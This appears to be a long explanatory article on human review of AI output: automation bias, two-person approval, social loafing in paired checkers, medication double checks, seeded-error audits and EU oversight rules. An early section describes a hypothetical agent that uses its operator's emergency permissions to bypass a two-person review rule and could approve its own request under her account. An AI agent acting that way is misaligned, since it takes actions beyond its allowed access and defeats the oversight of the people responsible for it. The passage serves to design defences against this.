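In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would also require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, after further outages. Amazon disputed the report's account of both AI's role and the company's policy, so it is uncertain whether the reported rule was adopted. It would be a form of maker and checker in which the checker knows more than the maker. The main difficulty would be the senior engineer's time. If eight colleagues each submitted five changes a day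 and a proper review took 15 minutes, she would need ten hours a day to review them all, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before she finished.

### Agents that inherit a person's permissions

An agent with the same permissions as the person who runs it can get around an approval rule without trying to. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve any change submitted through its code-review system. One engineer, Priya, has an emergency role that lets her alter the live database directly. She knows to use it only when the site is down. She starts an agent under her account and asks it to fix a slow report.

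The agent finds that rebuilding a table is the quickest solution. It could submit the change for review, but instead it runs the command on the live database with Priya's emergency role. The database confirms that the account has permission and records that Priya rebuilt the table. The company's software enforces the two-person rule only in the code-review system, and everywhere else the rule depends on employees knowing when to follow it. The change therefore went through without a break-in or a mistake by a reviewer.

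The same problem can affect the approvals. If the agent can use Priya's browser, it may be able to submit a request under its own name and approve it under hers. The log would then show two approvals, although only the agent had looked at the request.

To fix this, the company should first give the agent its own account, without the emergency role, so that it can't use every permission its operator has collected over the years. The company should also enforce the two-person rule at the database, so that it applies whichever tool the agent uses. The database would block each command to delete or rebuild a table until two people had approved it. NIST's control likewise calls for organisations to enforce dual authorisation for specified privileged commands.

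The system must also distinguish a person's approval from one an agent sends through her account, for example by requiring her to touch a physical security key. It should show both approvers the exact command and cancel their approvals if the agent changes it afterwards. The company can test all this on a copy of the database by telling the agent to delete a table with no approval, with one approval, and with an approval from its operator's own account.

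## What tests of two-person checking found

Even if no agent can get around a two-person rule, it still depends on how carefully two people check when each knows the other is checking too. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, mostly with students in simulated control rooms, and the results range from no benefit to pairs finding nearly twice as many faults as one person.

### Pairs in a simulated cockpit

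Skitka's crew experiment used the same flight simulation as her solo one. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Over four simulated flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. In each pair, the pilot kept the target centred and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

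The students received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people rely too heavily on such aids, which two kinds of error this causes, and how to prevent them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

Across all these conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either figure. Only the explanation of the errors helped, and it reduced the number of wrong directives participants followed but not the number of events they missed. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives (43 percent), compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31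 for those told they must.

The lack of any benefit from the second person is evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one. If one person misses 31 percent of unannounced events (1.85 of six), two people whose misses were independent would together miss about 10 percent (0.6 of six). With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, and the variation Skitka reports, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a gain of half an event.

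But the co-pilots only monitored, and pilots could act without their approval. A pilot could follow a wrong directive before the co-pilot had looked up from the multiplication task. Two-person authorisation would have required the co-pilot to confirm each response. Some co-pilots might then have read the gauge and others might have just pressed a second button, but the experiment can't show how they would have responded.

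Skitka's group also worked with NASA on a companion study, in which professional pilots flying a simulator in two-person crews still showed automation bias. The study had no pilots flying alone, so any claim about whether the second pilot helped has to rely on comparisons with pilots in other experiments.

Professional pilots can make the same mistakes as students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article does not say whether they flew alone or in crews. It also mentions a study by other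 researchers in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots who used paper checklists.

### Cross-checks in a simulated chemical plant

Skitka counted errors, so she could not tell whether the students in pairs had watched the instruments less or had watched just as much and missed the same things. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured the checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*.

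The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and changed the coolant in two tanks by opening and closing valves. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed what to do. The system made 144 diagnoses. Checking one fully required clicking on two readings, and a diagnosis that nobody started to check disappeared after five seconds.

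Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would supervise the automated system at the same time, and were told that only the team's result would count. The partners sat at separate workstations with a wall between them and could not talk. Their computers were not actually connected, so the two groups differed only in whether participants believed they were sharing the task.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
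|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person who believed she had a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent people, both making the solo effort (calculated) | 137 | 95% |
| Two independent people, both making the reduced effort (calculated) | 119.5 | 83% |

People who believed they had a partner checked a quarter less than people who worked alone. The pairs' combined total was higher than one person's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a real gain of this size, so it is stronger evidence that people check less when they think they have a partner than that adding a second person doesn't help.

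The last two rows separate the effect of reduced effort from that of overlapping omissions. If both partners had worked as hard as they did alone and their omissions had been independent, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Reduced effort alone would have lowered that to about 119.5. They covered slightly more than this, so overlapping omissions did not cause the shortfall. In the joint-miss formula, working with a partner raised *m* from 22 to 41 percent, while ρ was, if anything, slightly negative.

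Two partners made about 169 full checks between them, 57 more than one person alone, but covered only about 13 more diagnoses. The other 44 extra checks repeated ones the partner had already done.

The difference in checking between people with partners and people working alone grew during the session. Pairs clearly did better than individuals for about the first eight minutes. Then people working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the job, while those with partners checked slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost disappeared. A company that tried a two-person rule for a morning might therefore get better results than it would over the following month, although the 48-minute session was too short to show where the decline ends.

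The automated system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured participants' checks but not whether they caught errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added automation failures for participants to find. In two experiments with a similar mixture of tasks, participants worked alone, with a partner when only the team's performance counted, or with a partner when they also expected feedback on their own performance.

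Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than those working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. Partnered participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as those working alone, so their pairs did better than individuals.

A second person can still help even if working in a pair lowers each person's detection rate by 25 percent. Suppose someone working alone catches a share *s* of the failures, and each member of a pair catches 0.75*s*. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − 0.75*s*)². This is better than one person who knows she is alone when *s* is below about 0.89, and worse when *s* is above it. For example, if a reviewer would catch 60 percent alone, two loafing partners would catch about 70 percent. Loafing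 therefore does the most damage where individuals are already good, which is also where managers are most likely to think a second signature can do no harm.

An organisation that already seeds errors can give individual feedback with little extra effort, by privately telling each approver how many she caught. In the experiments, feedback came only after the work was finished, so expecting it was enough to produce the effect. One session can't show whether the effect would last six months if the figures arrived every Friday and had no consequences.

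### Whether the second checker sees the first result

In most offices, the second approver acts after the first and can see the first one's decision. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant where quality control was one of three tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. When the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, neither reduced their effort. When the second checker could see them and the first was highly reliable, she checked much less and found fewer of the remaining defects than someone working alone. She did not use the time saved to do better on the task that only she was responsible for.

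The first checker did not slack off even when his ratings were visible, probably because he knew someone would see them. Pairs also found more defects than individuals whether or not those ratings were visible. Making them visible reduced the benefit of the second check but did not eliminate it.

The second checker seems to respond to how well the first one performs. In another experiment that Cymek describes, proofreaders who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a study of ultrasound images of a copper part, experimenters told some inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced. He had found only 66 percent of the flaws, and the inspectors who were told about his experience found as many of the remaining flaws as those who were not. They evidently gave more weight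 to what they saw of his work than to his reputation.

Checking a reliable colleague less is sensible up to a point, for the same reason that checking a reliable AI less is. It becomes dangerous when the colleague has a bad day, or when their record is good because most of the cases were easy.

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same thing happens when people have nothing else to do. Participants searched simulated mammograms, in which the "tumour" was a letter E hidden in grey noise and the harmless look-alike was an F. The images were blurred, and participants moved the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time, which let the computer record where they looked and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets. A coloured frame appeared when someone took too long, but they could keep searching.

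In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector saw nothing of the first one's work. In the second, with 57, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. The experimenter had actually placed them, correctly marking every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80. The table shows the average number of targets found out of nine. The blind check results cover all the images, in sets of 80, and the visible check results cover only the last 80.

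| | Blind second check | Visible second check |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 3.58 (40%) | 3.21 (36%) |
| First inspector | 4.47 (50%) | 4.00 (44%) |
| Second inspector | 4.10 (46%) | 3.05 (34%) |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.38 (71%) | 6.06 (67%) |

In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than individuals did, and none of the differences between single inspectors was significant. Pairs in the first experiment found 71 percent of the targets, whereas two independent people who each matched the solo group would find about 64 percent. This gap was probably partly luck, because the people assigned to work alone happened to find fewer targets than the people assigned to pairs. When the prediction for independent inspectors is based on the actual results of the two people in each pair, it rises to 73 percent, close to the observed figure.

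Visible marks did change how people worked. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They also averaged 0.42 false alarms over the whole session, compared with 3.84 for first inspectors and 1.58 for people working alone. They seem to have become less willing to mark anything their colleague had left unmarked. This avoids needless follow-up when the colleague is right, but it would also make them less likely to catch something the colleague had missed.

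The experiment is a mild test of that danger. The last 80 images carried no marks, so the second inspector saw the same kind of screen as in the blind experiment, and people searched slightly more of the image once the marks stopped. In an office, a tired colleague still marks some things and misses others, which gives the second person less warning.

A machine can also be the first inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in images of circuit boards. Half the students worked without help. For the others, a robot arm appeared to photograph each board first, and red marks showed the defects it had supposedly found. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the session.

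People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, missing 15 percent, while people working after the robot found 3.30, missing 34 percent. Yet the two groups searched the same share of each board, took the same time and rated their own effort the same. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw.

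If they are right, an organisation can't rely on time stamps or scrolling records to show that reviewers are paying attention. The finding needs to be replicated, because it depends on five defects and the reported significance test appears to be one-sided. The result of a two-sided test would have fallen just short of the usual threshold. The finding also doesn't justify removing the robot, because the robot and the person together found about 94 of the 96 defects (98 percent), whereas people working alone found about 80 percent.

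### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have far more experience with double checks than any laboratory. Many require two nurses to verify the patient, the drug and the dose before giving high-risk medicines such as insulin or strong painkillers. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared either did not define an independent double check or did not examine whether nurses carried one out.

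That second failing makes the first hard to interpret. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms something the first has told her. If one nurse holds up a syringe and asks "Five milligrams, yes?", the other has heard the answer before she looks. Both kinds of check leave the same two signatures in the record. The review lists reasons nurses skip or shorten the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

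*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation from 2025, suggests that staff may leave out much of the double-check procedure. Participants prepared and gave an opioid in a room where the organisers had planted eight errors and hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six, but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any other item. Doctors did no better than nurses.

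Comparisons of real error rates have mostly been too small to show whether a second checker helps. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one registered nurse check medicines that had previously needed two, including insulin, cancer drugs and concentrated potassium chloride. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the true rate under single-checking could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth of the rate under double-checking to nearly four times it. The counts also include only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and a second nurse might increase reporting while reducing mistakes.

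The study of intensive care units found that double-checked prescriptions had a 30 percent lower risk of an omitted dose. But only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions involved an omitted dose, so chance could explain the difference. The staff who double-checked may also have been more careful in other ways.

Hospitals have seldom found out whether their double checks of drug doses were independent, so this evidence doesn't show that a properly independent check fails. A company with a two-person rule for AI output probably won't know whether its checks are independent either if it keeps only a log of approvals.

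### Double reading and face matching

Double reading of mammograms is closer to the experiments with hidden letters. According to Cymek's summary of the field studies, some found that it slightly increased the number of cancers detected, others found no increase, and one reported that the false alarms outweighed the additional cancers. A study comparing blind with visible second readings found that blind reading detected slightly more cancers but also caused slightly more false alarms. In the letter experiments, by contrast, pairs found about as many targets under either arrangement and raised slightly more false alarms when the marks were visible (4.28 compared with 3.00).

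The benefit was small in hospitals, compared with the near-doubling in the laboratory, probably for several reasons. The students working alone found only about 40 percent of the targets, which left a second person plenty to find. Radiologists miss a much smaller share of visible cancers, and the ones they miss tend to be difficult, so a colleague is likely to miss them too. In the laboratory, most misses were probably lapses. Cymek notes that more than one participant found even the hardest target, so none was impossible to see.

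The scoring also favoured the laboratory pairs, because the computer counted a target as found if either person had marked it. In a clinic, by contrast, an arbitrator may overrule the only reader who spotted a cancer.

Working in pairs does seem to help with face matching. *Unfamiliar face matching* (Dowsett and Burton, 2015) found in four experiments that pairs were more accurate than individuals, usually because the pair adopted its better member's answer. On difficult comparisons, though, both members improved. In two of the experiments, people who started out poor at the task also did better alone after working in a pair.

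These pairs talked to each other, which seems unwise under the formula for independent misses. Discussion can help when the better member can give reasons that the other recognises as good, for instance by pointing out the shape of an ear. It is less likely to help if the more senior member is the one who is wrong.

Software may be a better partner than a second person for this job. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) combined ratings that people and software had made separately. One forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined, plausibly because software and people make mistakes on different faces. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's answer, whereas the two people who must confirm a match under the EU AI Act will normally be looking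 at the system's proposal.

### Why some pairs help and others do not

Social-loafing theory explains a good part of these results. People loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when a colleague is doing well and when their work merely repeats that colleague's. Individual feedback removes the first condition, and it restored the pairs' advantage in 2018. Seeing a colleague's excellent record creates the other two, and the second checkers who saw such a record in 2022 loafed.

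The theory does not explain why people in the blind experiments worked as hard as people working alone. In the 2024 experiment, participants heard, as in 2016, that only the team's result would count, and their partners couldn't see what they had done, so by the theory they should have loafed. Having no other tasks may have mattered, but participants in the 2022 blind experiment had two other tasks and did not loaf either.

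The remaining possible explanation is the order of work. In 2016 the partners watched the same automated system at the same time, so each could hope the other was looking. In the blind experiments, one person finished a batch before the other received it, so each had a whole piece of work to complete, which may encourage people to treat it as their own. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, and most had about 20 people in each group, so a moderate amount of loafing could have gone undetected.

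The kind of error matters as much as motivation. A second person has a good chance of catching a lapse of attention, but not an error that neither person could recognise. If an engineer skims past a wrong file path in an agent's command, a second engineer can reasonably be expected to catch it. But if neither engineer knows that the billing system reads that file every night, the check needs to include someone from billing.

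A pair can also catch an error and fail to act on it. In most of the experiments by Cymek and her colleagues, an error that someone found counted automatically. Skitka's co-pilots had to speak up while the pilot was busy, and she did not record how often one of them noticed a problem and said nothing. A rule that lets either approver block an action without persuading the other is closer to the Cymek experiments, and should let fewer detected errors through. It will also stop more good decisions, as the 2024 results suggest: pairs in the blind experiment raised 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. False alarms were so rare, at about one in every hundred images, that the extra ones would hardly matter in that task. They would matter more to an approver who has 50 doubtful cases a day.

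### Two people and an AI

MASAI, a recent Swedish breast screening trial, came close to testing how many people should review an AI's work. Software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. The control group had ordinary double reading without AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that, among about 106,000 women, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading without it found 5.0. Radiologists in the software group did 44 percent fewer readings.

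That is a strong argument against requiring two people for every case when software can identify the cases most likely to need them. But the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they received. It had no group in which two people read every image with the AI's help, so it can't show what the second reader added to the high-risk cases or would have added to the others. Its result also depends on the software ranking cancers well, and few companies know whether the confidence score on an AI's legal summary indicates where the mistakes are as reliably.

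The circuit-board experiment can be used to estimate roughly how much a second person might add after a machine. People who saw the robot's marks missed 34 percent of the defects that the robot had missed, compared with about 15 percent for people who did not see the marks. The table assumes that an organisation can choose who sees the marks and that these rates stay the same when a second person joins. It gives the share of the machine's misses that everyone else would also miss, first with independent misses and then with a correlation of 0.5.

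| Who looks for the machine's misses | Missed by everyone, ρ = 0 | Missed by everyone, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the marks | 34% | 34% |
| One person who does not | 15% | 15% |
| Two people who both see the marks | 12% | 23% |
| One who sees the marks and one who does not | 5% | 14% |
| Two people who do not | 2% | 9% |

Two people who both see the machine's marks would do little better than one person who doesn't, and they would do worse if their misses were moderately correlated. The correlation is likely to be high, since the same unmarked area reassures both of them. It should be lower when only one of them sees the marks, so the 14 percent in the fourth row is probably too pessimistic.

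These rates come from only a few defects, and the second person might put in less effort, which would worsen the results in all the two-person rows. The person without marks also has to search everything, and someone must then combine her findings with the machine's. This adds a few seconds per circuit board, but it could mean a day's work for an AI's 40-page credit analysis. A company might reasonably ask the second person to judge only the two or three figures on which the loan depends, using the original accounts, before she opens the analysis.

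## Choosing, combining and auditing the controls

Few organisations have the staff to apply every safeguard to every decision, so they have to work out which failure they most need to prevent. They can't learn this from the log, where an approved mistake looks the same whether the reviewer never opened the file or read it and believed the AI anyway.

| Failure | Control that addresses it | How the control can fail |
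|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A checkpoint that asks for a specific fact from the evidence | The reviewer copies the fact from the AI's summary |
| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Recording one's own judgement first | The task is too big for the reviewer to do herself |
| Late discovery | Delayed execution | Nobody looks for mistakes during the delay |
| Group agreement | A challenger, preferably one who really disagrees | The group can ignore him |
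| Fatigue | Fewer requests, breaks or rotation | The next reviewer doesn't know what the last one knew |
| Unilateral action | Two-person authorisation | An agent uses a permission that bypasses the rule |

Suppose a company examines 30 wrong payments that its clerks approved. In 18 cases the clerk had not opened the invoice. In eight the clerk had opened it but accepted the AI's wrong figure, and in four nothing looked wrong until a supplier complained the next day. Most of the mistakes came from not looking at the invoice, so the company should probably start by making clerks type in its total rather than by adding a second approver, who might not open it either.

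No control in the table helps much if the reviewer wouldn't recognise the mistake even with the evidence in front of her. She needs training, or the case should go to a different reviewer.

Sometimes it is best to have no human reviewer. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, recommends barring people from interfering with a system that performs substantially better than they do, because their changes can make its results worse. This is reasonable if the comparison includes rare, serious mistakes as well as average accuracy. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. Human review is therefore most useful when the system is good enough to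 use but people can still catch some of its mistakes.

### How controls weaken one another

Suppose a company requires two people to approve each payment and then holds the payment for two days. Its risk manager assumes that each approver misses 30 percent of errors and that 40 percent of the errors they both miss would go unnoticed during the delay. She multiplies the three rates (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4) and expects 3.6 percent of errors to get through.

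But each approver takes less care because they know that a colleague also checks the payment and that somebody can still cancel it. If each misses half the errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 37.5 percent of errors get past both. The staff who could cancel a pending payment see two approvals and don't check it, so all of those errors take effect. A single reviewer who missed 30 percent of errors, with no colleague or delay to rely on, would have done better than all three controls together.

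These figures are invented, and the experiments described earlier mostly tested one control at a time, so neither shows how large the combined effect would be. The company can reduce it by giving each person a different check, so that each knows nobody else is doing theirs. The first approver could compare the payee with the contract, the second could compare the amount with the delivery record, and a named colleague could phone the supplier during the delay.

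Controls can also interfere with each other even when everyone works just as hard. If both approvers rotate on the same day, two newcomers may approve each other's misunderstandings, so it is better to stagger the rotations. If the first approver records her judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but the second sees both before deciding, the second has two answers to anchor on.

### Spending limited reviewer hours

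Many oversight rules don't account for how long reviewing takes. If an AI system produces 2,000 decisions a day that need approval, and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours, or about 17 people each reviewing for six hours. If a company gives the whole job to one person with five hours to spare, she has nine seconds for each decision.

If a reviewer checks only the riskiest 5 percent of 2,000 daily decisions, she has 100 to review and can spend three minutes on each. If two people must review each of those decisions, they need ten hours between them. Either way, the other 1,900 decisions take effect each day without review.

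The number of mistakes in those 1,900 decisions depends on how well the company can identify risk. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, or 40 a day, and the riskiest 100 decisions contain 20 of those errors. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors she sees will stop 14 and miss six. The other 20 never reach her, which adds up to 5,000 unreviewed errors over 250 working days.

The company might be able to afford another five hours of review each day. Suppose the next-riskiest 100 decisions contain six errors, and that two people reviewing the same case have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses:

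| Use of the extra five hours | Additional errors caught per day |
|---|---|
| A second reviewer for the riskiest 100 | About 2 |
| One reviewer for the next-riskiest 100 | About 4 |
| One reviewer for a random 100 of the other 1,900 | About 0.7 |

On these figures, a second reviewer is a poor way to catch more errors, although the company may still want one for the largest payments so that no one can act alone.

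The random sample catches the fewest errors, but it is the only one of the three that can show what the selection is missing. Over 20 working days it would cover 2,000 unselected decisions and find about 15 errors. If reviewers found errors as often in the random sample as in the riskiest 100, the company would know that its risk score was not helping to find errors. The company could start by choosing 20 of the reviewer's 100 daily cases at random.

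Errors in the unselected group may also follow a pattern. Suppose a benefits system misreads the payslips of people who work for several employers. Each sum is small and the system's reported confidence is high, so no reviewer sees these cases, and the same people lose money every month. The EDPS warned in its 2025 report that sampling can miss errors like this when a system works badly for a particular group. It added that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. It recommended representative samples, higher sampling rates where risk is high or confidence is low, and openness about the method.

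The checklist gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate for auditing decision logs. For this company that would be 200 decisions a day, or ten hours of work at three minutes each, which is twice the time its one reviewer has. The EDPS also suggests a maximum workload for each shift and says people doing oversight should have no other tasks at the same time.

### Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes

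An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by seeding errors. If they catch 28 of 40, the estimate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 82 percent. That is precise enough to show that reviewers are useful and miss a lot, but not to detect a moderate change. If they caught 22 of the next 40, the estimate would fall to 55 percent, but chance could easily explain the difference. Estimating the rate to within about five points would take roughly 320 seeded errors.

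Comparisons between individual reviewers are even less reliable, and a ranking published after one month would mostly reflect luck. If eight reviewers share the 40 errors, each sees five, and someone who catches all five could still have a long-run catch rate below 60 percent.

The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 30 percent of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the planted errors are obvious, the measured catch rate is 70 percent. If only one-third of the AI's real errors are obvious, the true rate is 50 percent. Past mistakes by the same system are therefore better test material than invented errors. The software must also block any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that it doesn't send money to a fictitious supplier.

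Blind re-review measures how well people catch real errors. A second person judges a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include both approved and rejected recommendations, because re-review can't measure under-reliance from approvals alone.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer caught 14 real errors in the sample and the second caught 15, including 10 that the first had also caught. The second reviewer therefore found 10 of the first one's 14, or 71 percent. If she caught the same share of all the errors, her 15 came from a total of 21. Together they found 19, so both missed about two. This assumes that their misses were independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, more than two remain.

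Review time is easy to record and helps identify the worst cases, since a reviewer who approves a 40-page credit analysis in nine seconds cannot have read it. But a long review is little evidence of a careful one, as the circuit-board experiment suggested.

Override rates are even easier to misread. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Like the approval rates of people who use coding agents, that figure means little until auditors know which recommendations were wrong. Managers should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting cases at random without reading them.

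### Threat images at airports

The best-known seeded errors are the threat images that airports insert into baggage X-rays. They appear at unpredictable intervals, and the software, called Threat Image Projection, immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions. It says that the unpredictability of the threat images prevents complacency, but gives no figures for this effect. The airport studies described earlier show that inserted threats are useful for measuring attention, but this is not evidence that they improve it.

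One plausible benefit of the tests is giving people something to find. If real threats are so rare that a screener may never see one, an occasional test knife gives her a reason to keep looking. Someone reviewing an AI system that errs once in 500 cases is in a similar position.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, which would inflate the measured detection rate. An inserted knife might have slightly sharper edges than a real one, and a planted invoice might come from a supplier nobody has heard of. Suppose reviewers recognise half the tests and catch all of those, but catch only 40 percent of the rest. The measured rate would be 70 percent, although their rate on real errors may be nearer 40. Immediate feedback could make this worse, because it shows reviewers which cases were tests. Feedback at the end of the week reveals less, but reviewers may no longer remember why they approved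 the case.

An organisation can check for this by comparing catch rates on new tests with those on tests it has used before. It can also ask someone who didn't create the tests to pick them out from among ordinary cases. If that person does much better than chance, the reviewers can probably spot the tests too. If reviewers catch most of the test errors but blind re-review finds many real errors they missed, they may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy.

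### What accountability adds

Telling reviewers that they will be accountable for their decisions takes almost no time or money. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. There seem to be few such studies, and Wilkins, in a thesis from Arizona State University, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

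A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers was less encouraging. Professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who themselves felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

This second finding came from an analysis after the fact, and conscientiousness may explain both why some pilots felt accountable and why they checked more. The two studies could also differ because professional pilots already answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction adds little to the accountability they feel. If so, a new accountability policy may increase checking more in a temporary clerk than in a radiologist.

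When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to remember cues that had not been there. A reviewer who writes down her reasons after approving a case might likewise cite, in good faith, evidence she never saw. An audit trail should therefore record which documents she opened, as well as her account of them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Few organisations would use an aid that was wrong 40 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence about whether accountability helps people catch rare mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues reviewed 35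 systematic reviews on AI in government and cautiously concluded that accountability mechanisms seem to counteract some of the effects of automation bias. They were surprised by how little of that literature dealt with automation bias.

Accountability also depends on what the person in charge wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes make worse decisions because they anticipate a third party's preferences. A reviewer whose manager chose the AI system may find it safer to approve its mistakes than to question them. The EDPS describes two cases where such pressure defeated oversight. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland,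 some local managers discouraged or forbade job-centre staff from overriding an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories.

Staff in both cases were held accountable for the wrong thing. It would be better to judge reviewers on whether they examined the evidence a case requires, even when their decision turns out to be wrong. After a failure, the EDPS wants organisations to investigate why the system allowed it instead of blaming the operator. Managers can still keep individual records if they use them to find such causes, for instance that everyone who missed an error had 300 cases that day.

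### What the EDPS asks organisations to do

According to a 2025 report by the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, oversight works only if overseers have a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's output, the authority to override it and the right intentions. The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover the people as well as the technology, including whether reviewers have enough time and whether they see the AI's answer too early. It also recommends training on examples of the system's failures and a second reviewer for critical decisions.

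The 2026 checklist turns much of this into items that an EU institution can tick. Several of them would produce real evidence about complacency:

- Managers receive regular figures on how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system.
- Staff inject anomalies and record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, as long as the tests don't affect members of the public or impair the reviewers' work.
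- Reviewers sometimes decide cases without the system's help, and they rotate between tasks.
- More than one person independently reviews decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and the institution records how often they disagree.

The checklist also includes a formal power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a new review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes. That review is easy to overlook, but an update may remove the errors that reviewers have learned to spot and introduce others they have never seen.

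The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool and says it is not designed for formal compliance assessments. The checklist doesn't specify how many errors reviewers should catch. An institution whose reviewers caught 28 of 40 seeded errors and one whose reviewers caught four could both tick the box for measuring detection, although the second would at least have learned that its reviewers missed most of the errors.

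### The limits of a duty to make people aware

Among other safeguards, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to supply it in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Providers control the interface and instructions, while the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) controls workload, staffing, training and working conditions.

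A provider might try to comply by displaying a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI, but a reviewer with nine seconds for each decision can't check anything, even if the notice has made them fully aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement. They argue that because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, courts should require measures that make the bias less likely. Another article obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that this includes a duty to enable awareness of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes.

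Enforcing either duty would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. Courts may also have no agreed right answer to compare a decision with, for example when judging whether a shortlist of job applicants was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect most evidence to come from experts who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps.

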